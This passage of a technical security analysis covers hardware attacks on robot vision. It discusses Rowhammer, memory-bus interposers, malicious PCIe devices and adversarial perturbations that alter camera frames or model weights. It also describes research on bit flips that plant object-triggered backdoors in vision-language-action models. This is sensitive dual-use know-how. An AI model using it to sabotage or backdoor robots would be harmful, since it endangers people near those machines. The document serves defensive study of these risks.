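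*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that overcame those defences. The attack, made public in September 2025, stays synchronised with the memory's refreshes and corrects itself when it misses one. It flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules tested and gave an ordinary program full control of a desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. Google took part in the work, and its *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes this as the first such takeover of a standard DDR5 desktop. However, the tests covered only SK Hynix modules from 2021 to 2024 and a single AMD platform, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*. The ETH Zurich group told The Hacker News in *RowHammer Attack* (2025) that the modules' built-in error correction did not prevent the attack.

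### The low-power memory in robots

Many robot boards use LPDDR, the low-power memory also found in phones. The JetRacer's Jetson Nano has LPDDR4, the Raspberry Pi 5 has LPDDR4X and the Yahboom's Jetson Orin NX has LPDDR5.

LPDDR4X is vulnerable to Rowhammer. Kogler and colleagues tested ten devices and flipped bits on five with LPDDR4X: two Chromebooks, a OnePlus 5T, a Pixel 3 and an HTC U11. The memory had a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their immediate neighbours. The Half-Double attack hammers a row two away from the target, and the defence's extra refreshes of the row in between add to the disturbance. On fully updated Chromebooks, the complete attack took less than 45 minutes on average to give an ordinary program control of the operating system.

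There is much less evidence on LPDDR5. The 20 LPDDR5 datasets in *FLIPPYRAM* contained no flips, but nearly all the computers in the study were PCs, and the tools targeted other kinds of memory. Heckel and colleagues' list of successful attacks includes LPDDR2, LPDDR3, LPDDR4 and LPDDR4X, but not LPDDR5. Finding no flips with an unsuitable tool is only weak evidence that memory is safe. On the more vulnerable Chromebook, an established attack produced no flips, while Half-Double produced 956 in the same time. DDR5 also looked fairly safe until researchers developed an attack specifically for it.

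### An attack on a robot's speed setting

The closest experiment to a Rowhammer attack on a robot is in a University of Louisville master's thesis, *Low-level memory attacks on edge assisted robotic applications* (Arnold, 2025). Arnold flipped real bits in the DDR3 memory of a computer that controlled several simulated robots. The computer ran ROS, a widely used set of robot software, and acted as an edge server, a nearby machine that does some of the robots' computing. A separate workstation simulated the robots.

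In the first of three attacks, targeted hammering produced about one bit flip a minute. When Arnold aimed the hammering at a variable that set a robot's speed, the speed changed measurably.

The second attack used a memory-saving feature of Linux called Kernel Same-page Merging. If two programs hold identical pages of data, the system keeps one copy and lets both read it. Normally, a program that writes to the shared page gets its own copy first, so the other program's data stay the same. A bit flip isn't a write, so the system makes no copy. Arnold's malicious program loaded the same configuration data as the victim, waited for the system to merge the pages and then flipped a bit in the shared one. One robot in a convoy sped up from 1 to 2 m/s and disrupted the formation, although the configuration file on disk was unchanged.

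The third attack also hid the change from anyone inspecting the malicious program's memory. After the flip, the program wrote the correct value back to its own data, which made the system separate the two copies and left only the victim with the wrong speed. The formation errors persisted and ended in a collision.

All three attacks changed control values rather than images. Page merging would hardly work on a frame buffer, because it requires two pages to stay identical for some time, and a camera constantly overwrites its buffers. But the victim's configuration data were small, predictable and permanent, so a single bit flip was enough for a lasting effect.

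### What flipped bits would do to a picture

At Arnold's rate of one flip a minute and 30 frames a second, at most one frame in 1,800 would contain a flipped bit. If each colour channel takes one byte, the flip changes one channel of one pixel by 1 to 128 levels out of 256. For four of the eight bits, the change is at most 8 levels. In the camera's NV12 format, a flip in a colour value would tint a block of four pixels. The camera overwrites the error when it next uses the buffer.

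Most of these flips would not even reach the network. In the pipeline of Nguyen and colleagues, cropping and bilinear resizing leave only about 35% of the brightness values in use (half the rows and 70% of the columns). With four buffers in rotation, a program that reads each frame within the first 33 of its 133 ms in memory would also miss about three quarters of the flips. The network's input would then change once in

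1,800 / (0.35 × 0.25) ≈ 20,600 frames,

or about every 11 minutes.

An attacker would need about 30,000 bit flips to write a 50×50-pixel adversarial patch into a stored frame. The patch contains 60,000 bits, and about half of them would differ from the ordinary pixels they replace. The flips would all have to occur in the right places and directions before the program reads the frame. At one flip a minute, this would take three weeks.

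Rowhammer can cause more than one flip a minute. In *FLIPPYRAM*, one tool found 46,486 flips in two DDR4 datasets. Kogler and colleagues tested a vulnerable DDR4 module on a laboratory board that let them switch off refresh. Conventional hammering for a few milliseconds on each of 32 rows caused 7,749 flips, or about 240 a row. At that rate, an attacker could damage several rows of a frame before the program read it.

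Rowhammer would only add noise to a stored frame, because the weak cells are in fixed places and the attacker can't create new ones. Hu, Brown and colleagues hammered 16 vulnerable graphics cards of the same model and found an average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte. At that density, a full-HD frame of 6.2 MB would contain about six weak bits out of 50 million. Since drivers reuse their buffers, the same few pixels would be vulnerable each time. Even if an attacker flipped all six bits in every frame, the picture would look much like one from a camera with a few defective pixels.

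The attacker also has little time, because opening a row recharges its cells. Every time the camera writes to a row or a program reads it, the attacker has to start again. When Kogler and colleagues simulated Half-Double on the laboratory board, hammering each of the 32 rows for 32 ms produced six flips in total, while 64 ms produced 173. A frame that waits 33 ms before the program reads it would be much harder to damage this way than data that stay in place.

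The main exception is the input tensor, if it holds 32-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, so a normalised brightness of 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A number that large would probably dominate the calculation and make the output for that frame meaningless. But at the density of weak cells found on the graphics cards, only about one 602 KB tensor in 50 would have one in such a position. The tensor also exists only briefly and may never leave the cache. Nobody appears to have tested this attack. The robot's software could also reject a nonsensical steering output more easily than a plausible wrong one.

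### Why attackers prefer the weights

The same rare flips are much more useful against a network's weights than against a frame, because the attacker can take hours to flip one bit and the error then lasts. If the model is public, the attacker also knows the weights in advance and can work out which bits matter most.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with ECC switched off, and produced eight flips. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%. The flip changed the top exponent bit of a weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point number, which can make a small weight 65,536 times larger. According to Hu, Brown and colleagues, finding the eight flips took about 30 hours. A camera delivers 3.2 million frames in that time, so eight altered pixels among them would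 be irrelevant.

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (August 2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues presented what they describe as the first bit-flip attack on such a model. They calculated which bits would change the robot's actions most and flipped them in software. On one set of simulated tasks, flipping three of these bits reduced the success rate from 88% to zero, while 300 random flips left it at 80%.

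They also tried the attack on a real robot arm that had to place a block in a bowl. With 100 selected bit flips, the arm failed in all 20 attempts. The unaltered model succeeded in 14 of 20, and a model with 100 random flips succeeded in 16 of 20. This is strong evidence that damaged weights can stop a real robot from working, but the comparison exaggerates how much the choice of weights matters, because the selected flips were nearly all in the sign bit, which has the largest effect, while the random ones were spread over all eight bit positions.

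The simulations also suggest why lasting errors are so harmful. Three flips changed each movement only moderately, but the errors added up over about 200 steps until the robot failed. A flipped pixel, by contrast, affects only one frame, and the robot can correct its course with the next one.

Nobody has shown that Rowhammer could produce these flips on a robot. The attacker would have to know the whole model and place the chosen weights in memory cells that flip in the right direction. Gao and colleagues consider one to five flips comparable to what earlier hardware attacks achieved, but they make no such claim for the 100 to 300 flips needed against models that build up a movement in several steps, the type used on the real arm.

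*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more discreet attack, which uses 68 selected bit flips to make a model fail only when a particular object, such as a red mug, is in view. In simulation, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on two models, OpenVLA-OFT and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Without the object, the robots' success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Gao and colleagues had tried to build a similar trigger, but their model stopped working in ordinary scenes too.

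The trigger in *FlipVLA* wasn't perfectly selective. With an upright or inverted orange mug in view, success fell to between 65% and 83%, depending on the angle. The study assumes that the attacker can flip exactly the chosen bits. If that were possible, the attacker could control when the robot fails by placing an object in front of the camera, without altering a frame.

### Taking over the computer first

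An attacker can also use Rowhammer to take control of the computer and then change frames with ordinary writes. The attacker flips a bit in a page table, which translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. A flip in the right entry can give the attacker's program access to the page table. The program can then edit the table to reach any part of memory, including the frame buffer.

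This avoids most of the difficulties with pixels. The attacker needs only one successful flip and can spend hours getting it. Afterwards the attacker can write a complete patch in microseconds, but still has to time the write correctly.

Several groups demonstrated this on graphics cards in 2026. GDDRHammer, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, and GeForge, a separate attack, gained access to main memory as well as the card's own memory. Both need the IOMMU to be off, as it is by default on many PCs, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach, from the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer, works with the IOMMU on. It corrupts the card's page tables, then exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host computer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption (U. of Toronto)* (2026).

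The same group's latest attack, GPUThor, also works with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* lists four workstation cards on which the attack gave an ordinary program full control of the host. GPUThor produces up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, according to CyberInsider (2026). If that figure compares flips per hour, GPUThor causes at most about 1.7 flips a second, or one for every 17 camera frames. That is much faster than Arnold's attack, but far too slow to draw a patch.

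| Attack | Graphics cards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | IOMMU and ECC off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060; flips also on RTX A6000 | IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | IOMMU on, ECC off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | ECC on |

All these cards use GDDR6, a type of memory designed for graphics. The results are directly relevant to a robot that carries a PC with one of these cards, if the attacker can run a program on the card. They are only weak evidence about a Jetson board. The GPU in the Yahboom's Orin NX belongs to the same Ampere generation as the cards, but the flips happen in the memory chips, and the Orin NX uses LPDDR5. Results varied even among graphics cards. Hu, Brown and colleagues flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards from the Ampere generation but on none of eight cards from the newer Ada generation, and they don't know why.

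NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice covers graphics cards and also systems-on-chip, the category that includes Jetson, according to OSG (2026), a research computing consortium. NVIDIA explicitly named Jetson in an earlier recommendation to switch on ECC, according to Rankiteo (2025), a site that collects security reports. This advice is a precaution and doesn't mean that anyone has flipped bits on a Jetson.

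Half-Double is better evidence of the risk to robot boards because it took over Arm-based Chromebooks with LPDDR4X, the same type of memory as in a Raspberry Pi 5. A GPU that shares the board's main memory might also be able to do the hammering. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which the GPU built into an Arm chip flipped bits in the LPDDR memory it shared with the main processor.

Once attackers control the operating system, they have little need to change frames. They could replace the network or send false commands to the motors, without having to finish within 33 ms. They might still prefer to alter the frames if they wanted a crash to look like a mistake by the robot's vision system.

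## What could a device on the memory bus or an expansion port do?

An attacker who can open a robot has more direct ways to change a frame than Rowhammer. A malicious card in an expansion slot could overwrite the pixels. An interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and the memory, could make the robot read an old frame instead of the newest one. Researchers have built both kinds of device and used them on PCs and servers, but nobody appears to have tried them on a robot's camera frames, so the effects described here are inferred from experiments with other data.

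### Reading the memory bus

Recent interposers have targeted cloud servers. Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV encrypt data before it reaches DRAM, so even the company running the server can't read a customer's secrets. An interposer lets anyone who can open the server record the encrypted traffic.

In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, used a purely passive device to record memory addresses, which the processor doesn't encrypt, and worked out a program's detailed pattern of memory use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment, but built their own setup, which reads DDR5 memory, for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple soldering irons. WireTap, an earlier attack from the same two universities, read DDR4 memory at a similarly low cost.

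The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks both exploit the fact that the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled values. According to Intel (2025), the WireTap researchers compiled a dictionary that matched scrambled values to the originals, a method that works for data with few possible values. With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted the keys a server uses to prove that it is genuine.

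If a robot board stores frames unencrypted, an attacker who can only read its memory would see the pictures and learn the buffer addresses and when the camera fills each buffer. Reading alone doesn't change a frame, but this information would help the attacker plan a change by other means.

The attacker would probably get only part of each camera frame. The TEE.fail setup records one memory channel, while the Intel servers it targets need at least 16. Chuang and colleagues therefore modified the operating system's kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel, and flushed the caches to force the data onto the bus. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) also lists a compromised kernel as a condition of the attack. An attacker who already controlled a robot's kernel wouldn't need an interposer.

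### Redirecting the robot to an old frame

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to alter some of the addresses on their way to the memory. Two addresses that the processor treats as separate then lead to the same cells, an effect known as aliasing. This let the researchers freely read and write memory that SGX was supposed to protect. The attack works on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory, and the device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

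The same group had already produced aliases without an interposer. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) used about $10 of equipment to rewrite the configuration chip on a memory module so that the module reported more memory than it had. Intel and AMD now check for aliases when the computer starts. An interposer can evade this check by passing addresses through unchanged during start-up and redirecting them later.

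On a robot, redirection could replace a new frame with an old one, so the attacker wouldn't have to compute any pixels. The old frame came from the robot's own camera, so nothing in it looks wrong. Checking its authentication tag may not expose the replacement either, because the tag was correct when the frame was new.

The attacker would still have to time the redirection. If the interposer permanently redirected all accesses for one buffer to another, the camera would write to the wrong buffer, but the program would read from that same buffer and usually get the right picture. To deliver an old frame, the interposer has to start redirecting after the camera has written the new one and before the program reads it. With four buffers in rotation at 30 frames a second, the other buffers hold frames up to 100 ms older. The car in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments covers 10 to 20 cm in that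 time.

Freezing the view for longer would be harder because the interposer would have to divert the camera's writes but not the program's reads. The two overlap in time, since the camera fills one buffer while the program reads another.

The old picture might also be out of place. Changing one bit of a row number moves an access by a fixed distance, always a power of two. In PC memory with 8 KB rows and 32 banks, and with the simplest mapping of addresses, one such distance is

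32 rows × 32 banks × 8,192 bytes = 8,388,608 bytes.

A full-HD colour frame takes up 6,220,800 bytes. If the buffers lie end to end, the redirected read lands about 2.2 MB, or a third of a frame, away from the corresponding pixel in the neighbouring buffer. The network would then receive parts of two old frames joined together. It would receive a single intact old frame only if the buffers happened to lie exactly the right distance apart.

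A more serious difficulty is that the interposer affects more than the camera frames. Changing an address bit can redirect accesses across much of the memory, including those to the operating system and the control software. In *REFault*, Gloor, Jattke and Razavi explain why it was hard to make the DDR5 interposer they built for laboratory research on Rowhammer more selective. Memory commands can follow each other within a few nanoseconds, and stopping a single one would have required sophisticated and costly electronics, so their device changes whole types of command for several milliseconds at a time. They also added a separate control server to restart the test computer when it crashed.

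In the attacks on servers, the attacker is assumed to run the machine and can keep important data away from the affected addresses. Someone who has only opened a robot's case lacks that control, so a cheap interposer would probably be more likely to crash the robot's computer than to feed it a convincing old frame.

Builders can't expect chip makers to solve this problem. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates can't fix the weakness. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). That may be reasonable for a server in a locked data centre, but it is less so for a delivery robot that works on the street.

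### Why soldered memory is harder to reach

The interposers described so far fit between a removable DRAM module and its slot. Servers and most desktop PCs use such modules, while the Jetson boards and the Raspberry Pi 5 have soldered LPDDR chips. A Jetson module plugs into a carrier board, but the memory wiring doesn't pass through that connector. Some other boards, including the first Raspberry Pi, have the memory stacked on top of the processor, which hides the connections between the two packages.

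To insert an interposer, an attacker would have to remove a chip with hundreds of tiny contacts, fit the extra board and solder everything back without degrading the signals. LPDDR also uses shorter wires than ordinary memory modules (SemiAnalysis, *The Memory Wall*), which probably leaves less tolerance for an added board.

There is little evidence on how much this raises the cost of an attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues list two fundamental defences, stronger encryption and "highly integrated memory". They note that integrated memory is limited in size and flexibility. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for protecting memory traffic, treats the bus and the memory modules as open to attack but excludes attacks on circuits inside a chip's package. Both suggest that specialists consider integrated memory much harder to attack. However, nobody appears to have published an interposer attack on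 soldered LPDDR or estimated what one would cost. For socketed memory, the cost of passive reading fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000 within a few years, so attacks on soldered memory may also become easier.

An Arm processor doesn't protect a robot from aliasing. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) used memory aliasing on Arm processors to compromise the Linux kernel and TrustZone, Arm's system for separating sensitive software from everything else. The attacker needed no kernel access. Checking for aliases at start-up added about one second to boot time.

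Socketed memory has another weakness, which matters for robots that carry an ordinary PC. The configuration chip on many consumer modules has no write protection, according to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026). Malicious software can therefore create aliases without anyone touching the machine. The computer operates as if it had extra memory, but Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* explains that some of the additional addresses lead to memory already in use. Boards with soldered memory often have no such chip, because the manufacturer knows which memory is fitted and can store its settings in the boot software.

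### Writing to the frame buffer through an expansion port

A malicious peripheral avoids most of these difficulties. PCI Express (PCIe) is the standard connection for graphics cards, network cards and fast storage. Many robot boards also have an M.2 slot, a smaller connector that usually carries PCIe, for a Wi-Fi card or solid-state drive. Thunderbolt carries PCIe through a cable, so the attacker may not have to open the case. A device connected in any of these ways can use DMA, just as the camera hardware does.

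If the IOMMU is off, the device can reach all of the computer's memory. In *Thunderhammer*, Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025) used a commercially available board that can read and change any memory location on such a machine. Such a board could write a complete adversarial patch into the frame buffer. It could also search the memory for the frame, so the attacker wouldn't need to know the buffer's address.

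The board has four PCIe lanes at 5 gigabits a second each. After encoding overhead, they carry about 2 GB a second in total. The table shows how long different changes would take at that speed.

| Data written | Bytes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 50×50 pixels | 7,500 | 4 microseconds |
| Network's 224×224 image, one byte per colour | 150,528 | 75 microseconds |
| 640×480 frame in NV12 | 460,800 | 0.23 ms |
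| Full-HD colour frame | 6,220,800 | 3.1 ms |

Real transfers would take somewhat longer because each packet also carries a header. Even so, the device could replace a whole full-HD frame in about a tenth of the 33 ms between frames.

The timing of the write still matters, but caches can be less of an obstacle than they are for an interposer. On an ordinary PC, the hardware keeps the processor's caches consistent with DMA writes, so the program reads the altered pixels even if the processor had cached the original ones. On Arm boards, this depends on the chip and the driver.

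Dumitru and colleagues point out that a peripheral could carry out their attack while also doing its normal job. A builder could therefore install a malicious Wi-Fi card or drive, believing it to be an ordinary one.

### What an IOMMU leaves open

An IOMMU can block these writes if it is on and the operating system lets each device reach only its own buffers. Some systems give trusted devices access to all of memory because this is faster. A malicious card with this access could write to the frame buffer as if there were no IOMMU. An earlier attack, Thunderclap, used a Thunderbolt device to exploit badly configured IOMMUs and could leak secrets or run the attacker's code on the computer.

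Even a configuration that tightly restricts memory access must let the camera's hardware write to the frame buffer, so a malicious video capture card can deliver false pixels through a permitted transfer.

No published survey appears to show how robot boards configure their IOMMUs, but related protections on embedded boards have failed. *Attacking TrustZone on devices lacking memory protection* (Stajnrod, Ben Yehuda and Zaidenberg, 2022) describes a DMA attack that worked on a Raspberry Pi because the board lacked a hardware protection TrustZone relies on. The embedded-software company sigma star (2026) broke the isolation between Linux and the secure part of the system on boards with NXP's i.MX 8M chip, even though that chip has the hardware to enforce it. Neither case involved camera frames or an IOMMU, but both are reasons for a builder to test the protection on the finished robot instead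 of relying on the chip's data sheet.

Thunderhammer shows that a correctly configured IOMMU isn't always enough either. The malicious device accesses only its own region of memory, so its requests pass the IOMMU's address checks, but it makes them so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows outside the region. Earlier attacks caused Rowhammer errors through network cards, and one of them, Throwhammer, could also get around the IOMMU. Dumitru and colleagues were the first to show Rowhammer from a general PCIe or Thunderbolt device against modern DDR4 memory.

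The tests covered three Intel desktops, two with DDR3 and one with DDR4. A commercially available board flipped bits in DDR3, but DDR4 required a redesign of the board's internal logic to control the timing of its requests. With the IOMMU on, the device still reproduced about 80% of the known flips on the DDR4 machine.

The researchers gave the attacker considerable help. They had already used software on the target computer to find which cells would flip, and wrote a special driver that assigned the device the memory next to those cells. A real peripheral would have to get a suitable region from an ordinary driver, by luck or by influencing how the system allocates memory. The researchers also didn't test Arm processors, LPDDR or DDR5. Their results prove that a device can change memory outside its permitted region, but not that a peripheral could choose which data to damage on a robot.

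As with other Rowhammer attacks, there are more useful targets than the pixels. The IOMMU's tables are also in DRAM, so flipping the right bit in them could in principle give the device access to the frame buffer. Dumitru and colleagues didn't attempt this.

One proposed defense is to have the circuits that connect PCIe devices to the processor limit how many requests a device can make per second. Hammering memory requires many small requests, whereas a drive or capture card can move the same amount of data in fewer, larger ones. The limit could therefore hinder the attack without reducing the bandwidth available to normal devices.

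## What happens to the robot when its frames are altered?

An altered frame can make a neural network give a wrong output while the robot still moves correctly. Most robots have software between the network and the motors that combines many frames, plans a path and limits how fast commands can change. This software often prevents a brief error from affecting the robot's movement, but an error that lasts or comes at a critical moment can still affect it. Nobody appears to have measured this with frames altered in memory. The evidence comes from researchers who changed pixels in software, put printed patterns in front of cameras or worked in simulation.

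### Why one wrong frame may do little

Self-driving software rarely acts on a single detection. A tracker follows each object over time and predicts where it will appear next. It accepts a new object only after the detector has found it in a set number of consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of missed frames as 6 for Baidu's Apollo driving software, 5 for Autoware.AI and 40 for a research tracker. At 30 frames a second, 6 frames last 0.2 seconds and 40 last 1.3 seconds.

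The same study tested five attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from object detectors. The researchers filmed the altered signs from 45 m down to 4 m, measured how often each detector missed them, and dropped detections at the same rates in a driving simulator. The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at any speed where it stopped reliably without the attack.

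A short calculation explains part of this result. If an attack fools the detector in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the chance of fooling it in R given frames in a row is pᴿ. For the strongest attack and Apollo's tracker that is

0.71⁶ ≈ 0.13,

and for the research tracker it is about one in a million. The attacks also worked worst where it mattered most. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to brake, and one detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 m. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns for the distances at which the car has to decide, violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. An attacker who writes to memory could make the change equally strong at every distance, but would have to find the sign in each frame.

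*SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on self-driving vehicles, found that 74.6% of the works it covered tested only the AI component and not the vehicle's behaviour. It cites a case in which an attack could fool the detector up to 98% of the time and still not affect the tracker.

The small cars used by Nguyen and colleagues have less protection because they have no tracker, and a simple controller turns each predicted point directly into a steering angle. However, the motors receive new commands only every 50 ms, and the motor software limits how sharply those commands can change.

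The robot's speed and the duration of the tampering limit the harm. At 1.5 m/s and 30 frames a second, a robot covers 5 cm per frame. If false frames make it follow a circle of 2 m radius instead of a straight line, and the steering reacts at once, then after travelling d metres it is 2(1 − cos(d/2)) metres to the side of its intended path.

| False frames in a row | Time | Distance covered | Sideways error |
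|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | 5 cm | 0.6 mm |
| 10 | 0.33 s | 50 cm | 6 cm |
| 30 | 1 s | 1.5 m | 54 cm |

Ten false frames push the robot about a hundred times as far off course as one does. A single false frame is nearly harmless here unless the robot is already within centimetres of an obstacle.

### How an error gets through

Shifting an object's detected position is a more efficient way to fool a tracker than hiding the object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes an attack that does this, making the tracker follow a false path. Two or three consecutive frames were enough on average, and a single frame worked in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the tracker's configuration. If the tracker keeps undetected objects for 60 frames, an attacker would have to hide the object for two seconds. After a shift, the true position may no longer match the tracker's prediction,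 so the error can continue after the false frames end.

Even small perception errors can cause failures if the path-planning software handles them badly. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) found errors that made two planners fail in simulated traffic, even though the perception output still scored very well on common quality measures. These errors were isolated cases, so an attacker would probably have to search for one.

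### Computing a perturbation

To change an image subtly, an attacker has to calculate which pixels affect the network's output, and in which direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and J measures how wrong the network's output is. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓJ indicates whether raising that value would increase or reduce J. The method uses only the gradient's sign and changes every value by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases J.

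The change to each value can be small because the effects of all 150,528 values in the steering network's input add up. If gᵢ is the gradient for value i, J rises by roughly ε Σ|gᵢ|. With random noise of the same strength, most of the effects cancel out. If all the gradients were equally large, the noise would typically change J by about 390 (√150,528) times less.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the calculation in smaller steps:

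xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ)))

The step size is α, and Π keeps every value within ε of the original. PGD is usually stronger because it recalculates the gradient as the image changes, but every step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

Both methods need the network's gradients, which normally requires a copy of its weights. The attacker must also finish the calculation within the 33 ms frame period and write the result into the buffer that holds the frame after resizing, because resizing would weaken a perturbation computed for the network's input.

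A patch computed beforehand avoids the time limit. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *ADVLA* that an earlier method took about 15 hours to compute one patch for a robot model on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. Their own iterative attack takes about 0.06 seconds per step on the same hardware. With six steps, it needs 0.36 seconds per image, and a camera would deliver almost 11 new frames in that time. A malicious peripheral could copy a finished patch into a frame in microseconds. However, a patch is much easier to see than the iterative attack's changes, and the patches in the memory trojan worked only when the circuit erased the pixels around them.

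### Altered frames on two small cars

Nguyen and colleagues ran both methods on working cars, along with several simpler attacks. Nearly all the attacks ran as software between the camera, the network and the motors. The results show how altered frames affect a car, but not whether an attacker could alter those frames through memory.

Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. The researchers used both the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3, but the figures in the table come only from the Yahboom. Steering deviation is the absolute difference between the steering value under attack and the average in undisturbed driving. For comparison, the steering value in a short log with the attack switched off is about 0.29.

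| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Random noise added to the frame | 0.196 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
| Frame replaced by a synthetic road image | 0.342 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Frames delayed | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Frames dropped | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
| False lane lines projected onto the floor | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |
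| Steering command overwritten | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |

PGD made processing take about 35 times as long. The researchers applied it only to every third frame, but if a normal frame takes 20 ms, as in the log, an attacked one takes about 0.7 seconds, far beyond the 33 ms limit. Delays alone hardly changed the steering, so most of PGD's effect on it probably came from the altered pixels. FGSM was much faster but still reduced the frame rate by a fifth, although the paper's text describes the rate as approximately unchanged.

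The settings make it hard to compare the two methods. The researchers set ε to 1 after normalisation, which corresponds to 57 or 58 of 255 brightness levels, so the changes were clearly visible. PGD started from random noise within that limit and then took ten steps of 0.01, which together can move a value by at most 0.1. Much of its perturbation was therefore probably noise, and a better-tuned attack might achieve the same effect with a smaller change.

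The results for the synthetic road image are the most relevant to memory tampering. The image changed the steering more than FGSM did, needed no gradients and barely slowed the car. FGSM and PGD slowed the car because they ran on its own processor. A malicious memory controller or peripheral wouldn't have to use that processor, so software that monitors processing time and frame rate would probably miss the attack.

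The study didn't measure lane departures or collisions. A large steering deviation suggests that the car left its path, but the figures don't show how far it strayed or whether it would have recovered.

### Making the car ahead seem farther away

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) did count collisions. They attacked OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system with more than 10,000 active users. Its network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images, and the cruise control adjusts the speed accordingly. As in the experiments on the small cars, malicious software altered the frames before the network processed them.

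The attack changed pixels only in the part of the picture containing the car ahead. It made that car seem gradually farther away, so the cruise control accelerated. No pixel value changed by more than 1.5% of the brightness range, or about four levels out of 255. Computing a perturbation from scratch for each frame would have taken too long at OpenPilot's 20 frames a second, so the attack software kept the previous one, moved and resized it to fit the car's new position, and then improved it.

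The attack also ran only when the car was within two to three seconds of the one ahead and approaching it. It caused a collision in all 1,000 simulated drives without safeguards. With random timing, the same method caused collisions in 3.5% of drives. At the right moment, random pixel changes caused collisions in 0.7% of drives, and a standard iterative attack did so in 53.4%.

The researchers then added a simulated driver, limits on acceleration and, in some tests, automatic emergency braking.

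| Safeguards | Collisions prevented | Collisions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and acceleration limits | 17.4% | 82.6% |
| The same, plus emergency braking that uses the altered frames | 17.4% | 82.6% |
| The same, plus emergency braking with its own unaltered camera | 51.3% | 48.7% |

Emergency braking was useless when it used the same altered frames. With its own camera, it activated in every drive, but often too late because the change was gradual. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react and, under the default settings, noticed a perturbation only if its average strength exceeded 15%. Without emergency braking, lowering that threshold to 1% cut the collision rate to 20.4%, and at 0.5% there were no collisions. The safeguards prevented every collision from the random and standard iterative attacks, whose changes were easier to see.

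These results suggest another reason an attacker who already controls a robot's computer might alter frames. When Zhou and colleagues overwrote the acceleration commands directly, an emergency braking system using the same camera reduced collisions to 20.3%, because it still received correct images of the road.

Adding radar didn't prevent the collisions either. OpenPilot uses a Kalman filter to combine radar and camera data. The filter weighs each measurement by its expected error and assumes errors average out to zero. The attack's changes stayed within the range of ordinary noise, but they all made the distance seem larger, so averaging couldn't remove them.

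When tested on the road in a Lexus running OpenPilot, the attack increased the estimated distance by about 15 m on average. In a separate test, the Lexus drove into a dummy car made of plastic pipe, although emergency braking had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, too late for a driver with average reactions.

Replaying old video was less reliable. When the first false frame matched the live view almost perfectly, 95.1% of simulated drives ended in a collision. With a rougher match, the car drifted into the next lane without hitting anything in 72.6% of drives. A simulated driver who intervened 2.5 seconds after the replay began prevented every collision. That test assumes the driver notices the switch immediately, and many robots operate without anyone watching them.

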